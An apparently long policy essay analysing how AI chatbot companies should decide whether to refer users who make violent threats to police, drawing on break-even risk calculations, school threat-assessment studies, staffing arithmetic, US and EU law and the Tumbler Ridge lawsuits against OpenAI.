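
Nobody has measured these quantities for chatbot users, and the answer moves a long way when they change:

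| Chance that a referral averts the attack (q) | Harm of the attack (H) | Refer when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10,000C | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 1,000C | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | 100C | 3.2% |
| 0.03 | 1,000C | 3.2% |

The rule is more useful for dividing up the work. Estimating p requires a close reading of the conversation, so the reviewer or specialist should do it. Estimating q requires experience of how police respond, and the staff who deal with them will have the most. The ratio of H to C is a moral judgement about how many harmless people the company may expose to the police to prevent one attack. Executives should make that judgement in advance and in writing, and answer for it publicly. An executive who intervenes in a single case is either estimating p with less information than the reviewer had or quietly changing the ratio for one user.

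The same reasoning supports Meta's rule on ambiguous cases. A needless message to a parent usually does much less damage than a needless police visit, so C is smaller and the threshold should be lower. This doesn't always hold, because the parent is sometimes the cause of the distress.

### Why so low a bar is hard to apply

Reviewers can't estimate p precisely. A skilled reviewer may be able to tell that a user who has bought a rifle and named a victim is more dangerous than one who is merely furious, but nobody can distinguish a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.5% by reading a conversation, although those figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Reviewers' estimates are also hard to check afterwards. If a company followed 300 users who each had a 0.33% chance of attacking someone, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did. It would need to follow thousands to learn much about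 how accurate the estimates were. In practice, a company has to sort cases into categories such as "named target and access to a weapon" and guess at the risk in each.

Police capacity is limited too, so q depends on how many other users the company refers. Officers who receive one report a month from OpenAI may visit the person that day, but they could not do that with fifty. If the extra reports cut q from 0.3 to 0.03, the break-even risk rises tenfold to 3.2%, and many referrals that looked worthwhile individually no longer are. Reports also get lost on the way, and TSPA notes that passing information between the thousands of local centres that handle American emergency calls can cause long delays. A company can raise q without changing its threshold, for example by arranging direct contacts with police, as O'Leary promised to do in Canada.

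The harm from a false alarm, C, is easy to underestimate because a few police encounters turn violent. Suppose H is a single death. If one police visit in a thousand killed someone who would otherwise have lived, C would be a thousandth of H before counting fear, arrests or legal bills. The rate for such visits is unknown and surely varies between countries. Where the police themselves are dangerous, TSPA suggests going through a large agency such as the FBI, which can decide what to pass on.

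A referral policy may also lead some users to stop confiding in the chatbot. The angry reaction to OpenAI's policy in 2025, which Al-Sibai described in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, is weak evidence of what people will do, and many objectors may have carried on as before. But if some users with violent thoughts stop confiding, they lose any calming effect the chatbot had, and the company loses its chance to notice them. The break-even rule leaves this out because it is applied to one user at a time, while the loss of trust comes from the policy as a whole.

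Police capacity, violent encounters and lost trust are reasons to set the threshold above 0.33%. Uncertainty about p is not, since a reviewer who can't put a number on the risk may be underestimating it. Still, the calculation makes it hard to defend a rule that reviewers may escalate only when a user is more likely than not to attack. With q at 0.3, such a rule would make sense only if an attack were little more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

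### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI's referrals have risen steeply. The company previously referred 15 to 30 cases in a typical year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of Wells's article in the Wall Street Journal. In a post of 30 October 2026, which Rijo quotes, OpenAI said that it had made "over 200" referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 in a year, about 27 to 53 times as many as before.

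The two figures may not be counts of the same thing. The first is a rough annual range reported in a newspaper, and the second is a company's count for three months. OpenAI has not said whether a case it reports to both the FBI and a local police force counts once or twice. Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The increase does not show that OpenAI's decisions have become more accurate. Looser criteria, more users, more sensitive software or greater fear of another Tumbler Ridge would also raise the number, and referring extra users at random could produce the same growth. The old figure doesn't prove that OpenAI was missing attackers either, because 15 to 30 referrals might have been about right if very few of the other users were dangerous.

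Even a count of arrests or prevented attacks would be hard to interpret for a single quarter. If each of 200 referred users had exactly the break-even risk of 1 in 301, the chance that none of them was going to attack anyone would be slightly better than even. OpenAI could therefore have made 200 false alarms and still have followed a defensible threshold. Over a year, 800 such referrals would include two or three attackers on average.

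OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news stories in support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accuse the farmer of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

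By those dates, the police detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and his case can't be one of the 200. The referral may well have saved a child, but one promising case is little evidence about the rest. The lawyer also complained that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked important context, because a violent message can look quite different beside the reply that prompted it. Whoever approves a referral should also check that the extract is fair to the user.

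Governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first six months of 2026. The company now appears to contact the police about dangerous users far more often than the police contact it in an emergency, so its choice of who makes that decision matters more.

### What the first reviewer may do alone

The threshold matters only for cases that the first reviewer forwards. Reviewers should not need a manager's permission to escalate a conversation. OpenAI's reviewers can escalate, but the company has not said whether they need permission.

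The break-even rule sets a much lower bar for escalation than for referral. A needless escalation takes perhaps half an hour of a specialist's time, and no police officer visits anyone. Requiring a manager's permission would let someone who may not have read the conversation, and who may be worrying about the backlog, block the escalation of a real threat. The manager should have only a right to be informed. A manager who thinks the reviewer is overreacting can send the specialist a note.

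Nervous reviewers may escalate everything. If they escalated 300 cases a day, a specialist team would need 150 hours a day to spend half an hour on each, and would soon start skimming. The company can limit unnecessary escalations by training reviewers and telling them what happened to the cases they escalated. It should not punish them for false alarms, or they'll learn not to escalate doubtful cases.

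Reviewers also need a way to appeal if the specialist says no. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had a duty to answer the employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025. A reviewer who disagrees with the specialist should be able to ask another one to read the case. One request per case is probably enough, since without a limit the most persistent employee would in effect make the decision.

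One person has to be able to dismiss most flags, because there are too many for two people to read them all. Dismissing a serious case should take more than one person, since that may be the last time anyone at the company looks at it. But if the reviewer decides which cases are serious, a reviewer who underrates a threat will also rate the case as minor, and no second person will see it.

Whether a case needs a second reader should therefore depend on facts that are easy to check. A company could require one whenever the user has named a target, claims to have a weapon or is trying to get one, has an earlier flag for violence, or is about to be banned for violence. The man who threatened his supervisor meets the first condition, so the reviewer could not close his case alone, even if they were confident that he was only venting. If the two readers disagree, the case is escalated.

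A second reading need not take much staff time. If a company had 5,000 violence flags a week and 4% of them met one of the conditions, second readings of twenty minutes each would take about 67 hours a week, less than two full-time jobs. How much this helps depends on whether the second reader forms a separate opinion. It would produce more needless escalations, but a specialist would still review those cases before any referral to the police.

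Reviewers at OpenAI can also "deprioritize" a flag as low risk. Depending on how the queue works, a case could then wait indefinitely without anyone deciding to close it. To prevent that, a case that meets one of the conditions should go to the specialist automatically if nobody has decided it by the end of the shift.

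## Giving the decision to an on-call specialist or a review board

After a first reviewer escalates a case, the company can have either one trained person or a group decide it. OpenAI has not said which it uses, and its April 2026 post gave no time limit for the decision. Helplines, firms that monitor pupils' computers and school threat-assessment teams face similar decisions and have published more about how they make them.

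### One person on duty

The Nightline Association is a charity that guides many of the telephone helplines UK students run for other students. Under its *Risk of Imminent Harm to Others Policy*, a volunteer who hears a threat first asks questions, such as where the caller is and whether the intended victim is there too. If the answers confirm that the caller means to hurt someone within minutes or hours, the volunteer calls 999, the British emergency number, and tells the safeguarding lead afterwards. If the caller has bought a sharp object but is only considering using it, the volunteer passes the case to the helpline's parent body.

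Student volunteers can hold this authority because they call the police only when someone is in immediate danger, and they can ask the caller about anything unclear. A specialist at a chatbot company has to decide from text alone and under a looser test than "minutes or hours", so the job needs someone more experienced. TSPA also recommends hiring experienced professionals for cases that policy doesn't settle. The best candidates are probably first reviewers who have already read hundreds of alarming conversations. Before joining the rota, each could decide a set of old cases, and the company could compare their answers with those of its existing specialists.

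A local police force's threat-assessment unit can also be as small as a single officer, according to Good Morning America's report on a US Secret Service guide. Unlike an AI company's on-call specialist, however, that officer can visit the person at home.

Dangerous messages arrive at any hour. In winter, nine-to-five shifts in London, San Francisco and Singapore cover all 24 hours, with no overlap for handing over cases. In summer, the clocks change in London and San Francisco but not in Singapore, so nobody is on duty for one hour a day. The woman in Florida first threatened the sheriff's office at 10:10 on a Saturday morning, London time, and wrote about the gun early on Sunday afternoon, Singapore time. Daytime staff in those cities could have read both messages, but only if they worked weekends.

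Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and training. Adding a backup doubles that. The workload is harder to estimate. The 200 or so referrals that Rijo reported for OpenAI's third quarter come to about two a day. If one escalated case in ten leads to a referral, each eight-hour shift brings about seven cases, which one person could read in three and a half hours at half an hour per case. If only one in fifty does, each shift brings 36 cases and 18 hours of reading, so the company would need three specialists on duty.

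The specialist should be able to ban a user, refer a user or send the case to a board without asking anyone. The company can still decide some cases in advance. Smoothwall, a firm that monitors pupils' computer use, has its staff judge each alert in context but requires a phone call in certain cases, such as a direct statement that a pupil is going to commit suicide. A chatbot company could likewise require a referral whenever a user claims to be armed and on the way to a target, so that a tired specialist could not talk themselves out of making one.

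An hour seems a reasonable limit for other urgent cases, since OpenAI already aims to review trusted-contact warnings in less than that. If the specialist hasn't opened the case after fifteen minutes, the system should page the backup, and fifteen minutes later a duty manager. The last person in the chain has to be the first reviewer, who escalated the case and is certain to be awake. If a user seems to be on the way to an attack and nobody answers, that reviewer should make the call, as Nightline trusts its student volunteers to do.

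### Calling the police

An employee in Singapore can't reach a dispatcher in Florida by dialling 911, so the company needs a direct number for the right call centre. The full list of these numbers is confidential, and TSPA expects that only organisations reporting many emergencies can get it. A small company may have to go through a national agency or an existing contact. It should work out which to use before an emergency, when, as TSPA's guidance on child safety warns, not knowing whom to call becomes an acute problem.

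TSPA describes a basic script for phone referrals and a template for written ones, so that staff pass on the facts quickly and calmly. A good script would have the specialist read the user's exact words, then state separately what the company infers from them and how sure it is. In August, San Francisco officers got only Anthropic's paraphrase of the threat against its chief executive.

Police officers may ring back with questions an hour later, so the specialist should stay responsible for the case until a named colleague takes it over. At Nightline, volunteers make the emergency call, and the parent body instead handles all later contact with the police. A company with a daytime team for police requests could divide the work the same way.

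The specialist then writes down what the user said, which of the listed warning signs were present, when each step happened and who took the call. Managers receive this record afterwards, though some organisations involve them earlier. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Crisis and Escalation Pathways* requires staff to notify a supervisor immediately and complete a "high-risk consultation" when there is a threat of violence. Notifying a supervisor does no harm as long as the specialist doesn't have to wait for a reply, but a compulsory consultation can easily become a second approval.

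### Mistakes and exhaustion

A specialist working alone may misjudge whether a user is joking or making a threat. A second specialist can catch some of these mistakes by reading the conversation without knowing what the first one thought.

In an urgent case, the specialist should be able to refer the user to the police before a colleague reads the case, because waiting uses up the time that the arrangement is meant to save. Closing a serious case is less urgent, so it should require a second specialist's agreement. However, this gives a specialist at the end of a long shift a reason to refer a case, since closing it would require finding a colleague who agrees. The company can weaken that temptation by requiring the same written record for either decision and having a colleague read every urgent referral within the next hour. If the colleague disagrees, the company can call the police again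 and tell them so, perhaps before anyone has visited the user.

Two specialists with the same training will make some of the same mistakes. Both may fail to recognise a song lyric, for instance, or may not know how teenagers in another country talk. To catch these mistakes, the company needs someone with different knowledge rather than another specialist with the same training.

Adding a second reader doesn't reduce exhaustion and may make it worse, since two people then read the same disturbing material. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. The essay *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (2026) argues that counselling after a shift is far from enough for people who do this work. It calls for limits on exposure, rotation to other tasks, realistic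 quotas and a real right to refuse. These proposals are untested, but they suit the job of the specialist, who sees only the worst conversations. Regular weeks away from the rota would raise the number of people needed above five.

A company too small to staff an on-call specialist or a review board can buy the service. Helpshift advertises threat analysts who work around the clock and alert local authorities. Its *Protect Your Platform and Save Lives with 24/7 Real-Life Threat Escalation* describes how one of the company's analysts helped save a child after an overdose. This is a sales page, and a single rescue doesn't show how often the analysts are wrong. Outsourcing also moves the exposure to another firm's staff without reducing it.

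### How a review board would work

A review board is worth convening only if its members know different things. Five people would be enough for most hard cases: an investigator who has read the user's other conversations, a clinician, a threat-assessment expert, a lawyer, and someone to represent privacy and civil liberties.

A clinician may lack the training to double as the threat-assessment expert. Someone who treats depression well may never have had to judge whether a fantasy about a supervisor is turning into a plan. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases*, a study of attacks in Germany, found that the experts who assessed some of the students beforehand had too little training in threat assessment and in handling signs such as revenge fantasies.

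Most of the German schools also called in psychologists or other counselling experts late. The researchers cite earlier work in which staff preferred the ordinary school routine even for students who had access to weapons and had made repeated threats. They suspect, but can't show, that staff wanted to spare the student stigma and the school embarrassment. Employees of an AI company could hesitate for similar reasons, so a written rule should require them to refer certain cases to the board. It could cover any serious but non-urgent case that the specialist can't settle, any case on which two specialists disagree, and any user the board previously cleared who triggers a new flag for violence.

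The board should meet by video at a fixed hour every day, including weekends, and each member needs a deputy. A quorum of three would be workable if one of them is always the threat-assessment expert. If the board hears seven cases a day for twenty minutes each, its five members spend almost twelve hours in total, while a specialist would read the same cases in three and a half hours.

If a review board decides by vote, its members may vote on the wrong question. Suppose all five think there is a 1% chance that a user will attack someone. If the chair asks whether the user is dangerous, each can honestly answer "probably not", and the board dismisses the case unanimously, even though the risk is three times the break-even level of 0.33%. Before discussing a case, each member should instead write down how likely an attack seems, even if only as a rough category, and compare that with the company's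 threshold. Writing this down first helps keep the most senior or most confident person from setting everyone's answer.

If a referral required unanimity, any member of the board could block it. A simple majority avoids that, but makes no one person accountable for the result. It is better for the chair to decide after hearing the others, and to record who disagreed and why. The threat-assessment expert is probably the best chair, since the lawyer also has to think about the company's liability. A member who disagrees with the decision should get written reasons, but a second hearing only if new evidence arrives.

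### What happened when schools set up teams

The closest arrangement that researchers have studied at length is the threat-assessment team in American schools. *School Safety Concerns and Solutions* states that 82% of public schools reported having such a team or a similar group by 2022–23, and describes the evidence on their effectiveness as mixed.

Virginia required a threat assessment team in every public school from July 2014. Under state law, each team must include members with expertise in counselling, instruction, school administration and law enforcement. For *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy*, Cornell and Maeng (2020) asked each school to describe up to five cases from 2014–15: the most serious, the least serious and the three most recent. They collected 1,865 threats against other people. In 97% of them, the school knew of no attempt to carry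 out the threat. Students carried out 13 threats, mostly in fights, and the most dangerous weapon the researchers mention is a pen. Schools said they had averted another 49 attempts, all of them batteries or stabbings.

The National Institute of Justice's *The Value of Threat Assessment Teams* (2019) cites similar results from a later year as evidence that threat assessment has been "very effective in Virginia". Cornell and Maeng are more cautious, pointing out that many of the threats were not serious and might not have been carried out even without a team. Cornell, who developed the guidelines that some of these schools use, has no obvious motive to understate the method's effectiveness.

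Two newer studies, both co-written by Cornell, found violence more often. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 166 schools in five states, and *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 1,692 schools in Florida.

| Schools | Threat cases | Followed by an attack or attempt | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2014–15 | 1,865 | 3% | none reported |
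| Five states | 2,349 | 10% | 7 |
| Florida | 14,126 | 11% | 38 |

The gap may come from what schools count as an attempt. *Behavioral Threat Assessment Outcomes in School Settings* (Daviess, 2026) reports that schools in the five-state study averted about a quarter of the 234 attempts, and that another 44% injured nobody. In two smaller studies that Daviess reviewed, the rate was 2.5% in one and 17% in the other.

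For a company considering a board, it matters more that the teams could tell serious threats from transient (not serious) ones. In the two large studies, 22% to 33% of the threats that teams judged serious led to an attempt, compared with 7% or 8% of those they judged transient. These figures may understate the teams' skill, because schools supervise and help the students they worry about, which should prevent some attacks. They may also overstate it, because staff who are watching a student closely will notice scuffles they would otherwise miss.

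These results do not show that a group decides better than one person, because the studies did not compare teams with trained individuals. Even *A Retrospective Study of School Safety Conditions in High Schools*, by Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, grouped its 280 Virginia high schools by procedure: 95 used the Virginia guidelines, 131 used another method of threat assessment and 54 used none. The teams' accuracy may come from the written guidelines, in which case a specialist who followed them might do just as well. The research is also narrow. According to *Holding collaboration together*, one systematic review found that 18 of 23 articles on threat assessment in schools concerned some version of Cornell's guidelines.

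Team members' own opinions are a poor guide to how well a team works. When Virginia's schools rated how closely their teams had followed procedure, half gave themselves ten out of ten. *School team fidelity in behavioral threat assessment* (Cornell, Konold and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 584 team members and found that those who reported following the procedure more closely also thought they prevented more violence, but both answers came from the same people. *Protecting Educators* reports that when researchers introduced crisis teams in 98 German schools, the team members felt safer but the rest of the staff did not.

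A team can also be set up but rarely or never meet. In 2017–18, 13.4% of Virginia's school teams never met, and another 10.3% met once. Some of those schools may have had no threats to discuss, but a chatbot company with millions of users would have them.

Teams have made fatal mistakes as well. In 2013 a high-school student in Colorado killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a "low-level risk". Daviess writes that the team had not considered all the available information and did not follow up enough on its safety plan. A reassuring assessment can also do harm later. *BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (2026), from CNA, the American research organisation that also published Daviess's review, describes people who took comfort from an earlier finding that a student posed no violent threat. Reviewers at an AI company could make the same mistake if they saw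 that the board had already dismissed concerns about a user. They should be able to read the board's reasons, but a new flag for violence should reopen the case.

### What a company cannot copy from a school

Under the Secret Service's 2018 guide for schools, a team interviews people, reads the student's social media and class assignments, reviews academic, disciplinary and police records, and considers searching the student's locker. Campus Safety's *A Guide for Conducting Threat Assessments in Schools* adds that the team tries to build rapport so that people will tell it more. A chatbot company has the user's messages and some account data. If the man who threatened his supervisor was repeating a line from a film, a school team could find out by asking him.

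Much of the benefit of a school team meeting probably comes from its members knowing different things about a student. The teacher may know that the student's marks have collapsed, and the counsellor may know why. At an AI company, nobody on the board has met the user, and all five members read the same transcript. They can still interpret it differently, but meeting is less useful when nobody has new facts to add.

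School teams also have many options before they involve the police. The guide's fourth step is to set a threshold for police involvement, which implies that the school leads the process, as CNA (2025) observed. Most cases begin before the student has done anything criminal. In Virginia, teams notified the student's parents in 82% of cases and increased monitoring in 55%, and about 61% of threats ended with an explanation or an apology. Only 1% of cases led to an arrest. A company worried about an adult's threat against someone else has far fewer options, so its board would have to consider the police in cases where a school would call a parent.

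A company also cannot use the schools' attack rates to estimate the chance that a flagged chatbot user will commit murder. A tenth of the cases that school teams assessed led to an attempted attack, but those cases involved students whom somebody at the school had reported, and many of the later "attacks" were fights between children.

### When the board runs out of time

If a board postpones a case until tomorrow, the police hear nothing today, just as if the board had decided against a referral, and no member has to feel responsible for that. OpenAI may have left the Tumbler Ridge account unreported this way.

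A default can remove this danger. If the board has not decided within 24 hours, the specialist on duty makes the referral without further approval. Under this rule, members who oppose a referral have to show up and argue against it. When a Claude user threatened Anthropic's chief executive on a Friday afternoon in August, the company called the police the following Tuesday. If staff had opened the case promptly and sent it to a board, the rule would have led to a call by Saturday evening at the latest.

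If undecided cases go to the police by default, a backlog could lead to police visits that the board never approved. For example, if twenty cases a day reach a board that can hear seven, the other thirteen would be reported to the police because the company hired too few people. The default should therefore apply only where the specialist has already recommended a referral. Other undecided cases should return to the specialist, who must decide them before the shift ends. A board member who wants a referral could also force one by staying away to prevent a quorum, so the company should have deputies ready and record absences. Frequent defaults would be a sign that the board is too slow or too small.

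A default that takes effect at a deadline helps only when a group fails to decide. If OpenAI's executives considered the account in June 2025 and refused a referral, as the plaintiffs allege, a deadline would not have changed the outcome. The default would also fail if a lawyer could delay the referral indefinitely, so any power to block a referral needs the same time limit.

### Splitting the cases by urgency

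The specialist is fast and the board has wider knowledge, so a company can use both and divide cases between them. Nightline already divides its cases this way, with the volunteer acting on immediate threats and the parent body receiving the rest.

Whether a case goes to the on-call specialist or the review board should depend on whether the user could act before the board decides. This test is easier to apply than "imminent" because the specialist can compare the user's timing with the board's. Users seldom give a date, so if the timing is unknown and the user has both a named target and access to a weapon, the specialist should treat the case as urgent.

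| Case | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User claims to be armed and on the way to a target | nobody; referral is compulsory | immediately | first reviewer calls the police |
| User could act before the board decides | specialist | one hour | backup, then duty manager, then first reviewer |
| Serious, but not urgent | chair of the board | 24 hours | refer if the specialist recommended it; otherwise the specialist decides |

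In every row that involves a choice, one identifiable person makes it, so the company can later establish who was responsible. The weakness is that the specialist decides which row a case falls into. A confident specialist could call every case urgent and never consult the board, while a nervous one could send it nearly every case. The company can watch for both problems by comparing how often each specialist consults the board, since specialists on similar shifts should see a similar mix of cases.

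The case of the man who lost his job shows how the specialist and the board would divide the work. He asked when the staff car park empties and threatened his supervisor an hour later, in the evening. He could be waiting there the next day before a board has reached a decision, so the specialist has to take the case. If the specialist thinks there is even a one in a hundred chance that he means it, calling the police that night is the better choice by the break-even figure. The board can read the conversation the next day, and if the clinician or the investigator notices something the specialist missed, the company can tell the police.

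If the user had never asked about the car park and had written only that the supervisor would be sorry one day, the specialist could have left the case for the board. The board would then have had up to a day to read two weeks of drafts and decide whether his anger was turning into a plan.

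## The law, and what lawyers and executives may approve or block

A specialist who is ready to call the police may still have to wait for a lawyer's approval, or for an executive who wants to see serious cases first. Whether either should be able to delay the call depends partly on how much discretion the law leaves the company. American law leaves companies very wide discretion over threats of violence, though European law may leave much less.

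| Law | What triggers it | Must the company act? | Does it cover chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A (US) | knowledge of child sexual abuse material | yes, by reporting to NCMEC | yes |
| Stored Communications Act (US) | good-faith belief in an emergency that threatens life or serious injury | no, but it may disclose | unsettled |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (EU) | suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | yes, by telling the authorities | unsettled |
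| *Tarasoff* rule (California) | a patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | yes, by protecting the victim | so far it binds therapists |

### What American companies must report, and what they may

The duty to report child sexual abuse material begins when a company knows about it, whether or not a child is in immediate danger. A company that fails to report risks a fine of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to TSPA. Companies must also preserve what they report. Lawyers and executives have no say over whether to report, because blocking a report would break the law.

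For threats of violence, the main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents. One exception allows, but does not require, a company to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Cheon and colleagues note that the exception covers only communications relating to the emergency. In the invented case of the man who lost his job, the company could send police the threat against his supervisor and probably the question about the car park, but not what he had told ChatGPT about his marriage.

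OpenAI's revised test fits poorly with the words "without delay." OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, but the account's owner did not attack anyone for another eight months, and a danger that distant is not obviously an emergency. Still, the Act's standard is what the company honestly believed at the time, and a specialist who can't tell when a user will act could reasonably believe that the police need to know today.

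A different exception lets a company disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, even when there is no emergency. Anthropic might rely on it if a user threatened to bomb its headquarters. A company may therefore be freer under the Act to report a threat against its own building than a threat against a school, a difference that is hard to defend on safety grounds.

The emergency exception covers disclosure to government bodies, which the Act defines as American ones, so it is an awkward basis for sending a Canadian user's messages straight to the RCMP. A company can avoid the problem by going through the FBI, as OpenAI did with the Brazilian farmer.

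### Whether the Act covers chatbots at all

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that conversations with chatbots, including the replies, should count as electronic communications under the Act, even though Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind and a chatbot user isn't writing to another person. Pfefferkorn's reason is that courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications for more than twenty years, although a computer is at the other end. Pfefferkorn also found that a federal agent had cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that the agent may have copied a template. Panellists at an event described by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

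On 3 December 2026, a federal court in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had raised the Act as a reason to keep chat logs secret, and it had the burden of proof. Another company could argue the point better and win, so the question remains open.

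A win would also have constrained OpenAI, because if the Act covers ChatGPT, each of the company's 200 or so referrals a quarter has to fit one of the exceptions. If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, the company is freer to call the police, and users have to rely more on its own promises. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) describes companies as applying emergency rules built for email to material that is unusually intimate and hard to interpret.

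A company can't know whether the courts will decide that the Act applies, but acting as if it does is a small burden. The company needs an honest belief that there is an emergency, and somebody has to hold that belief. Anthropic and Microsoft mention a belief in their policies but don't specify whose. Of the six large companies that Cheon and colleagues examined, only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer a user. If the specialist who read the whole conversation believes there is an emergency and a lawyer who read a summary doesn't, the specialist's belief is surely the better evidence of good faith.

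### A European duty with an unclear reach

Companies have less choice under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 18, any hosting provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The danger need not be imminent. The case of the man who threatened his supervisor would easily meet this test if he lived in Lyon, but if he lived in Ohio, the company could choose whether to report him.

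It is unclear whether a chatbot company is a hosting provider. In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, Kaun (2026) argues that it is, because it stores users' prompts at their request. Kaun works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules. The paper cites the case of a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after reportedly planning the attack with ChatGPT. One argument against treating the company as a host is that its chatbot writes much of the text it stores, which isn't true of an ordinary host.

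The EU now regulates ChatGPT more closely but hasn't answered this question. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to public security. Regulators may then ask how it handles dangerous users, but a general duty to manage risk doesn't oblige anyone to report a particular person. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and consider it an open question whether the EU will ever designate the chat function separately.

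OpenAI serves users in most of Europe through an Irish company. In its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI (2026) states that both this company and the American one "may" disclose data to prevent an emergency. If Article 18 applies, the Irish company must make a referral once its staff have the required suspicion, and no lawyer or executive there could lawfully stop it. OpenAI would then need either a separate European rule or a worldwide rule that meets the European requirement. Under the worldwide rule, it would refer more harmless Americans to the police. Cheon and colleagues found no company that had published different criteria for different countries.

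### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American courts have sometimes required people to act on a threat they heard in confidence. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he should be confined and alerted the campus police. Officers found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her.

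Tarasoff's parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California later put the rule into statute, and therapists now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to warn and four that recognise neither.

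The doctors in the original case called the police, but the police response didn't protect the victim. This is one reason the rule now includes warning the potential victim. An AI company would find it harder to give that warning. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover disclosures to private people, so a company that forwarded the man's messages to his supervisor might violate the Act even though it was following the spirit of the rule.

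Lior proposes a narrow duty for AI companies, limited to conversations that their software has flagged as dangerous. Lior argues, in part, that therapists must break strict professional confidentiality to warn anyone, while AI companies owe users much weaker confidentiality and so have less reason to stay silent. Cheon and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that conversations with AI need strong protection because people confide in chatbots and companies hold so much information and power. Lior is probably right about current law, but people can expect privacy even where the law gives them little, and disclosure would still damage their trust in the chatbot.

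Lior also raises objections to the proposal. Trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and moderators have less training. Violent talk is common online, so there would be many false alarms. Poddar named his victim, but many chatbot users don't threaten anyone in particular, and courts disagree about how identifiable a victim must be. If the user in the Tumbler Ridge cases described scenes of gun violence without naming a school or a person, OpenAI might have owed the victims no duty even under a version of the rule that covered AI companies.

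If a company's duty depends on what it knows, the company also has a reason to know less. Lior thinks courts would reject deliberate ignorance, at least now that the danger is so well known. They may find it harder to object to a product built for privacy. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with Meta AI, and Christakis points out that a company that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm.

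If courts do extend the duty, it will affect who should decide whether to escalate. The *Tarasoff* rule depends on what the professional who assessed the patient concluded or should have concluded. At an AI company, that professional is the investigator or specialist. An executive who overruled that person would be rejecting the company's best evidence that the danger was real, which would greatly help a plaintiff's case.

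### Where the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits stand

OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits in federal court in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

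One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in a 29 October filing that OpenAI had a duty like a therapist's because ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answered on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That is a strong answer if the court looks only at the statute. But Stacey wants the court to extend the reasoning behind the therapist's duty to a new relationship, and the lack of a licence doesn't show that the reasoning doesn't apply.

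OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. This defence is much more relevant to the complaints about what ChatGPT told the attacker than to whether the company should have called the police.

The two sides have also disagreed about where to hold the trial. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September and argued that British Columbia was the more suitable place. The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families might recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful death rules. A move to Canada would also weaken the *Tarasoff* argument, since a Californian precedent doesn't bind Canadian courts.

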